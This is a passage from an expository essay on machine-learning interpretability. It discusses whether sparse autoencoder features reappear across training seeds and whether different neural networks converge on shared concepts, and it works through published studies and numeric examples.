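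In another failure, a general feature stays silent when a more specific one is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "dog" along (1, 0) and whatever is special about terriers along (0, 1). Every terrier is a dog, so a text about a terrier gives the vector (1, 1). An SAE can rebuild this vector perfectly in two ways:

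- It can use a dog feature and a terrier feature, each at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$.
- It can use a single terrier feature that points along (1, 1), at strength $\sqrt 2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

Training favours the option with the lower loss, so the dog feature is active for wolfhounds and sheepdogs but not for terriers, even though the model's own vector contains just as much "dog" in all three cases.

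Chanin and colleagues found a real example of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active for most words that begin with S but inactive for "short", which had its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature had a small component along the direction for an initial S, and the feature was active strongly enough to compensate for the component's small size. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the component along the S direction, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, a feature for words that begin with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them.

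Absorption could make two runs differ if it affected different words in each. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their SAEs, though they warn that the available measure may not suit the part of the network they studied. So absorption can't yet explain why more than half of their features failed to reappear.

### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Two runs can show only whether a feature reappeared once. To estimate how likely each feature is to reappear, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, and all of them saw the same activations in the same order. For each feature $i$ in one run, the researchers counted the other runs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

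$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of runs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. The researchers called a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05, so an unstable feature reappeared in no more than four of the other 95 runs.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all features | 52% | 10% |
| Average share of text positions where active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
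| Descriptions that contain the word "substring" | 11% | 39% |
| Descriptions that contain the word "phrase" | 32% | 4% |

More than half of the features recurred nearly always or nearly never, as the nine Pythia runs suggested, but 38% fell in between. Many unstable features responded to fragments of spelling, such as "cran" in "cranberries" and "cranium". Stable features more often responded to a phrase such as "no longer" or to a group of words with related meanings.

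The stable features also contributed most to the rebuilt vectors and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word. The researchers switched off a number of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable features were less active. Switching off the stable features did much more damage to both. So if a second run loses a tenth of the features, the lost ones probably made much less than a tenth of the total contribution.

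Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the features were stable at the usual threshold, which is good evidence that the stable features in the trained model reflect something it learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly, so a high score is poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

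### Why 30% and 75% don't conflict

The average of $\hat p_i$ is the share of features that one would expect to find again in a second run. In that respect it is the same kind of figure as the 30% for Llama. But almost everything else about the two studies differs:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Features in each SAE | about 131,000 | 16,384 |
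| Must match | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| Matching | one-to-one | many-to-one |

The type of matching explains little of the gap. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share with nearest-neighbour matching, and Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same set of matched features with one-to-one matching. Requiring a match on both the encoder and the decoder could matter much more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied a looser and a stricter standard to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% also met a version of Paulo and Belrose's standard.

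That is an extreme case, and it involves images rather than a language model. Still, a change of standard can produce a larger gap than the one between 30% and 75%. Dictionary size probably contributes too, since larger dictionaries overlapped less in Paulo and Belrose's tests. So we can't tell from the two figures whether Llama's features are less reproducible than GPT-2's. To find out, we would need to test SAEs of comparable size on both models by a single standard.

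### Different directions in the same space

A missing match doesn't always mean that the second run missed something. Suppose that a first run finds three features at right angles, and that one of them, for dogs, points along (1, 0, 0). A second run also finds three directions at right angles. The squares of their cosine similarities with the dog direction must add up to 1, so if all three are equally similar to it, each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt 3\approx 0.58$. For example, the directions could be

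$$u_1=(0.58,\ 0.71,\ 0.41),\quad u_2=(0.58,\ -0.71,\ 0.41),\quad u_3=(0.58,\ 0,\ -0.82)$$

None of these reaches 0.7, so the dog feature counts as missing. But the features from the two runs span the same space, so the second run has lost nothing, and $0.58\,(u_1+u_2+u_3)$ gives back (1, 0, 0), apart from rounding.

All the features can fail to match in this way. If the first run's directions are the three axes, and the second run's are (2, 2, −1), (−1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2), each divided by 3, then no direction from one run has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction from the other. Two runs can therefore have a match rate of zero even when they describe the same three-dimensional space.

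Gerasimov and colleagues think something like this happens in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also accounted for much of the variation among another run's. They then built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while those in the plane had an average reappearance rate of about 0.25. The plane itself was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

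The evidence from GPT-2 is less specific than the three-dimensional example. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions. Even a randomly chosen space of 475 dimensions would contain about 62% of an average vector's squared length. The unstable features share some structure across runs, but not in the form of a few small spaces that each belong to one concept. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

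If the three concepts often occur separately, training an SAE should favour the original axes over the tilted directions. For a text that contains only the dog concept at strength 1, the first run uses one feature and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, while the second run needs three features at strength 0.58 and incurs a penalty of $1.73\lambda$. The choice between sets of directions is arbitrary only if the model's activations don't pick out particular directions within the space. Instability that arises for this reason suggests that the concept occupies a space of several dimensions in the model and has no single direction.

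The months of the year could be such a case. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports that Mistral 7B, another open model, arranges them in a ring. In an ordinary SAE, twelve features contributed most to the ring. If only one feature can be active at a time, twelve evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to $\sin 15^\circ\approx 26\%$ of a vector's length, and 24 directions halve it to 13%. Adding directions always reduces the error further, so the ring has no natural number of features. Dalili and Mahdavi instead let one dictionary item cover a whole space, and one such item contained the complete ring. Their method also reduced absorption, but it rebuilt the activation vectors less accurately.

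More training data won't necessarily make two runs find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The rebuilt vectors were already nearly as accurate as the reference's, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether an SAE's features have stabilized. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two runs will find the same features if training succeeds and all the best solutions contain the same features. The proof doesn't cover cases where several different sets of features are equally good. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features stopped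 falling at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

### Making features more repeatable

A researcher can try to make one set of features better than the rest by changing what training rewards. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\right)$$

On Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of surviving features that strictly matched across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%, but it also eliminated about 90% of the features. In one comparison, 16,384 features survived without the penalty and 1,699 with it. Applying the percentages to those counts, the number of reproducible features rose from under about 330 to about 590, which is a much smaller proportional increase than the rise in the share.

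Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but they did not test this. The surviving features were somewhat more useful for steering. Steering with them changed the model's text in the expected direction in 13% of trials, compared with 6% without the penalty. The 13% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description to test against.

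Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. But some of the chosen features moved towards less reproducible directions during that training, which suggests that such directions help to rebuild activations.

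### Removing a feature and its match

A match between two directions doesn't show that the two features do the same job. They may point the same way but be active in different places. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing a feature from a network's activations and measuring the change in the output. He then put the feature back, removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the two changes:

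$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta_{\text{match}}-\delta_{\text{first}}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta_{\text{first}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{first}}$ and $\delta_{\text{match}}$ are the changes that the two removals cause, and the sums run over a set of images. The pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A match would only just pass if removing it had the same kind of effect but half as large.

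In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched feature pairs passed the test. No pair passed when the second sparse autoencoder had random directions. In the 12% setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed. The networks were vision models, so the results may not carry over to language models.

Some simple algebra helps to explain why 0.7 is not enough. At the layer where the researcher removes the feature, the error is

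$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the two features agree on where they are active, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second relative to the first. For any given $c$, the error is smallest if the features agree perfectly on where they are active ($\rho=1$) and $r=c$, which gives $1-c^2$. With $c=0.7$ the error is at least 0.51, more than twice the limit. To pass at this layer, a pair needs a cosine similarity of at least $\sqrt{0.75}\approx 0.87$. Passing at this layer is not quite the same as passing at the output, but Li found that the two results agreed for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

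Li's experiment also suggests that unstable features are not just different descriptions of a shared space. If they were, a combination of features from the second run should be able to replace a first-run feature that has no good match. Li fitted the best weighted combination of all the second SAE's features to each feature from the first. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 weakly matched pairs, and the combination passed for no more than 11 of them.

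A likely reason is that a shared space guarantees only that the right directions are available. In the three-dimensional example, the second run can replace the dog feature only if $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are all active at the right strengths whenever the dog feature is. Each SAE has its own rules for when its features are active, and a fixed set of weights can't correct for differences between those rules. This test would be worth repeating on GPT-2, where the evidence for a shared space comes from directions alone.

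### The tool and the model

Failing to find a concept in a single SAE run is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If one SAE has no dog feature, another trained with a different random seed may have one. The model could also represent dogs in a form that no single feature captures, such as a ring, or through several breed features that have absorbed the general dog feature.

A feature that reappears in every run is not necessarily one of the model's own units. Every run uses the same kind of SAE and the same penalty, so all of them can make the same mistake. If merging "blue" and "square" lowers the penalty in one run, it will probably do so in the next, so "blue square" could be a very stable feature even if the network represents colours and shapes separately. The comparison with a random network shows that stable features depend on what the model learned, but interventions are still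 needed to show that the SAE has divided it up as the model does.

Instability most damages the idea that each item in an SAE's dictionary is one of the model's concepts. It does less damage to the broader claim that the model has a direction for each concept, because an SAE might miss an existing direction, and researchers can also look for directions using other methods, such as training probes or testing the directions' effects on later words. It hardly affects Churchland's similarity view, since the distances between the model's activation vectors for dogs, wolves and cars are the same whichever SAE someone trains on them.

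Suppose five SAEs trained on the same layer give five different dog features, with pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.6. If removing any one of them makes the model worse at the same questions about dogs and doesn't change its answers about cars, it would be reasonable to say that the model has a dog concept that none of the five features describes exactly. If each removal affects a different set of questions, the layer may have no single dog concept.

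## Whether different networks arrive at the same concepts

Two SAEs trained on the same layer analyse the same vectors, but separately trained networks have no units in common, so researchers have to compare how each network arranges the things it represents. Laakso and Cottrell did this with small colour networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that large networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of a cave whose inhabitants see only the shadows of real things.

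Part of their case is a proof about an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. It concerns networks that learn to tell observations that occurred close together from observations that didn't. The ideal network of this kind makes the inner product of its vectors for $a$ and $b$ equal, apart from a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If dogs make up 2% of all observations but 20% of those close to a lead, the value for a dog and a lead is $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. In this world, dogs and leads appear together exactly as often in captions as in pictures, so a text network and a vision network learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one, and Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also expect convergence for less formal reasons. Fewer solutions work for many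 tasks than for a few, and larger networks should be better at finding good solutions and more likely to find simple ones.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities in one network with all those in another. Both networks receive the same inputs, or matching ones such as photographs and their captions. One subtracts each network's average vector from all its vectors, then calculates the inner product of every pair. This gives a table of similarities for each network, $K$ and $L$, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

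$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Every pair counts, including pairs as unrelated as an orange and Bill Gates. Huh and colleagues thought this too strict and mainly used mutual nearest neighbours, which considers only the $k$ items closest to each item:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $S_A(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s nearest neighbours in network A, and the numerator counts the neighbours that item $i$ has in both networks. If a dog's three nearest neighbours are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one network, and a wolf, a cat and a leash in the other, the dog scores 2/3.

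Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. In a comparison of text with images, vision models received 1,024 Wikipedia images and language models received the captions. The score was the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both models. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. This is still well above the chance level of about 0.01.

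### Corrections for chance

Some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated networks get higher CKA scores as the number of units grows relative to the number of inputs. Two sets of noise with $d$ independent units and $n$ inputs have an expected CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096. Real units are correlated, which lowers these figures, but wider networks still score higher by chance. Measures that compare each input's $k$ nearest neighbours have a chance score of $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width.

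Depth inflates similarity scores too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and finding the best score again, many times over. They took as their threshold, $\tau$, a score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, and rescaled the real score $s$:

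$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The correction turns a score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.8 into 0.25. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in the distances between them.

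In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA covers the whole space and uses exact similarities, whereas nearest neighbours covers small regions and ignores exact distances. They therefore built each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than expected by chance, and better models generally shared more, so they argue that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

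The two measures are less independent than this suggests. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. That probably helps explain why the tree scores correlated at 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour scores.

Their results on distance are more informative. They put each network's distances on a common scale and gave every shared neighbour or link a weight of

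$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{t}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two distances and a smaller $t$ is stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t=1$ and 0.39 at $t=0.1$. The nearest-neighbour scores kept 86% of their value at the first setting and 39% at the second, which would fit typical differences of very roughly 10% to 17%. So the distances between shared neighbours weren't wildly different, though distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be alike anyway. As the standard became stricter, the advantage of better models shrank, which is the main reason to doubt that networks are converging on exact distances.

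### Neighbours in a larger crowd

Comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 is a coarse test. The nearest items to a photograph of a car may include almost any vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items. With that many to choose from, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car.

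As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 on the ten nearest neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 on the single nearest neighbour. Even the lower scores are far above chance. Agreement between two image models or two text models held steady as the collection grew, so the larger collection didn't make the test impossible. Agreement between text and image models also held steady when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

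Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models agree about broad categories but organise the members of each category differently. Longer captions had raised agreement in the original study, but richer captions didn't produce fine-grained agreement in theirs, and the gains in agreement from stronger language models levelled off among recent ones. On Churchland's theory, a vision model and a language model might have roughly the same concept of a dog but quite different concepts of a terrier.

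### Translation without paired examples

A more demanding test is to turn one network's vectors into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text embedding models, which represent each passage as one vector. Their method, vec2vec, trains on a million vectors from each of two models, but the two sets come from different passages, so it never receives an example of how both models represent the same passage. Churchland similarly suggested fitting one person's figure of concepts onto another's.

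The method uses small networks to carry vectors from either model into a common space and out again into either model. Training rewards four things:

- Translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from real ones. Another network learns to tell them apart, and the translator learns to produce vectors that it misclassifies. The same applies to vectors in the common space.
- A vector that enters the common space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
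- A vector translated into the other model and back should also come back unchanged.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

To score a translation, the researchers checked whether the closest real vector in the second model belonged to the same passage. The first three rows below cover text models built on different base models, and all the translators had trained on Wikipedia-based questions and answers:

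| Test | Passages to choose from | Correct passage closest |
|---|---|---|
| New questions and answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Translation to or from CLIP, a model of both images and text | 8,192 | 0–72% |

When two models shared a base model, using the vectors without translation found the right passage at least 99% of the time in the first test, so only the unrelated pairs are much use for judging translation. Average cosine similarity would have been a poor guide to success. For one unrelated pair, a rival method reached an average similarity of 0.85 but almost never found the right passage, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and found it 95% of the time.

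Training was also unreliable, with only 3 of 15 runs for an unrelated pair reaching 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, but someone with no paired examples would need another way to identify a good run.

Even so, the successes show that two arrangements of vectors can be irregular enough to determine which vector in one corresponds to which in the other, as Churchland expected of large networks. But both models' passages came from the same source, so the same topics were about equally common in each set. If one model's passages had been about cookery and the other's about law, vec2vec would have had much less to match. The models also have similar purposes, since designers train embedding models to put passages with similar meanings close together. Jha and colleagues' version of the hypothesis covers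 only networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input.

### One set of features for several models

Researchers can't use cosine similarity to match SAE features from different models, because the features' directions lie in different spaces. They can instead compare when the features are active. If a feature in one model is active at the same mentions of dogs as a feature in another, the two are a plausible match. Huh and colleagues describe similar work that found "Rosetta neurons" in vision models. These are individual units that respond to the same patterns in several networks.

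Another option is to train a single SAE for several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps the activations of four language models into a common space, then trains an SAE on the mapped vectors without indicating which model produced each one. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. To compare two models on the same text, the researchers divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. The scores were between 0.59 and 0.61. If two models share $x$ of their 32 active features, the score is $x/(64-x)$, so 0.6 means that they share 24. Scores were just as high with OLMo, a fifth model that wasn't used to train the SAE.

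This is useful evidence that one dictionary can describe several models, including a new one, but weaker evidence that the models had the same features to begin with, because the mapping had already brought their vectors into one space. A researcher could fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights and measure how much overlap it produces. They could also remove a shared feature from each model and compare the effects, as Li did with SAEs from different seeds.

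### High scores for different reasons

Dujmović and colleagues show that networks relying on different properties of the input can get a high or low similarity score depending on the test items. Suppose items are plotted by two properties, with birds around (1, 3), bicycles around (3, 1), dogs around (1, 1) and aeroplanes around (3, 3). One system's similarities depend on the distance between points, and another's only on the angle between them, measured from the origin. Both systems represent birds and bicycles as different, but the second represents dogs and aeroplanes as similar because they lie in the same direction from the origin.

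Birds and bicycles differ in both distance and angle, so both systems separate them and the score is high. Dogs and aeroplanes differ in distance but not in angle, so only the first system separates them and the score is low. Neither system changed between the tests. A researcher who used only birds and bicycles would have had no sign that the systems worked differently.

The tasks that networks learn can also affect their similarity scores less than one would expect. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks that each learned to report two properties of their input, some easier than others. Ideally, networks that had learned the same two tasks would have been the most similar, but the actual scores departed substantially from this pattern.

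Different networks can have similar representations even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Presumably, untrained networks of similar design mostly preserve similarities already in the input, such as those between two sentences that share many words. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and data.

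That conclusion is stronger than the two scores support. Untrained networks might agree about wording and trained ones about meaning, in which case the trained networks' lower score would reflect a more interesting kind of agreement. Similarity in the input also doesn't easily explain why text and image models agree, since a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog on a beach" have almost nothing in common on the surface.

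Even allowing for these criticisms, capable networks group things into similar broad kinds much more than chance would predict, and some text models' representations are similar enough to translate from one model to another. But there is little evidence that networks are converging on the same exact distances between representations, or that text and image models are converging on the same fine distinctions.

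### One network during training

A single network's concepts can also change during training. Its units keep their places, so researchers can compare directions from different saved stages. Barez and colleagues found that these directions drift, but they can drift without changing how they are arranged relative to one another. Suppose a dog direction starts at (1, 0), a danger direction starts at (0, 1), and the whole space rotates so that they move to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The distances between the network's vectors stay the same, but a probe that still uses the old dog direction now gives a dog at strength 5 a score of 3 instead of 5, and gives danger at strength 5 a score of −4 instead of 0.

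Both directions changed but their arrangement persisted, as in representational drift in the brain. The network could keep using the arrangement correctly because training adjusts the later layers at the same time. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that a network has lost a concept during training.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose, can change how a network's representations are arranged. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and Huh and colleagues found that its representations agreed with those of language models more than other vision models' did. This agreement fell after CLIP was fine-tuned to sort images into fixed categories. A caption may mention what a dog is doing and where, details a network doesn't need if it only has to name the animal. Gröger and colleagues, however, found the same trend in agreement with language models whether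 or not the video models had been fine-tuned.

These comparisons concern whole arrangements, so they can't show whether a particular feature survived fine-tuning. An SAE trained before fine-tuning may fit the later vectors badly, and its dog feature could then stop activating even though the network still represented dogs. Training one SAE before fine-tuning and another after wouldn't settle this, because features also differ between SAEs trained with different seeds. A better test would train SAEs with several seeds at each stage and check whether removing the matched features damages the same answers about dogs before and after fine-tuning.

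### Shared concepts or shared data

Language models learn from much the same text, so some similarity in how they arrange words is to be expected. The shared text may also explain Hu, Niu and Varma's finding that words move similarly in different models. In the proof about the idealised world, agreement comes entirely from how often things occur together in the training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but reports that there is no consensus on what networks are converging to.

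Networks can share a concept because they were trained on the same data, just as two people can have similar concepts of dogs partly because they grew up with the same language and the same kinds of animal. But networks can also learn the same coincidental patterns from that data. If two vision models both detected fluffiness instead of dogs, agreement from a third model trained on the same photographs would add no evidence that they had learned the concept of a dog. Agreement between text and image models is better evidence, because captions and photographs are less likely to share a coincidence of this sort. However, people tend to photograph and write about the same things, so the two kinds of data aren't independent.

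*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a further standard for what fixes content, the convergence hypothesis may count spurious correlations as representation. It recommends studying how representations contribute to a system's tasks. Existing work on stitching partly does this. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map. Huh and colleagues describe a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise scenes that still worked well when stitched together. In another case, a single linear map let a language model answer questions about images from a vision model's output. The later layers could evidently use what the other network supplied, although the map had to be learned. But Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks agree in what they do while their internal representations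 differ, so shared function doesn't require a shared arrangement.

Researchers could test for a shared concept more directly by swapping "dog" for "cat" in one language model, translating the resulting change into a second model's space, and applying it there. If the second model then answered questions about the animal as if it were a cat, the two models' representations would match in role as well as in position.

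One could isolate the effect of the data by training another model on text that constantly mentions dogs alongside teapots. Its representations of dogs and teapots would probably be closer together than those in other models. But if it still used "dog" for the right animals and answered the same questions about them correctly, it would be odd to say that it had no concept of a dog, or that its concept was of something else.
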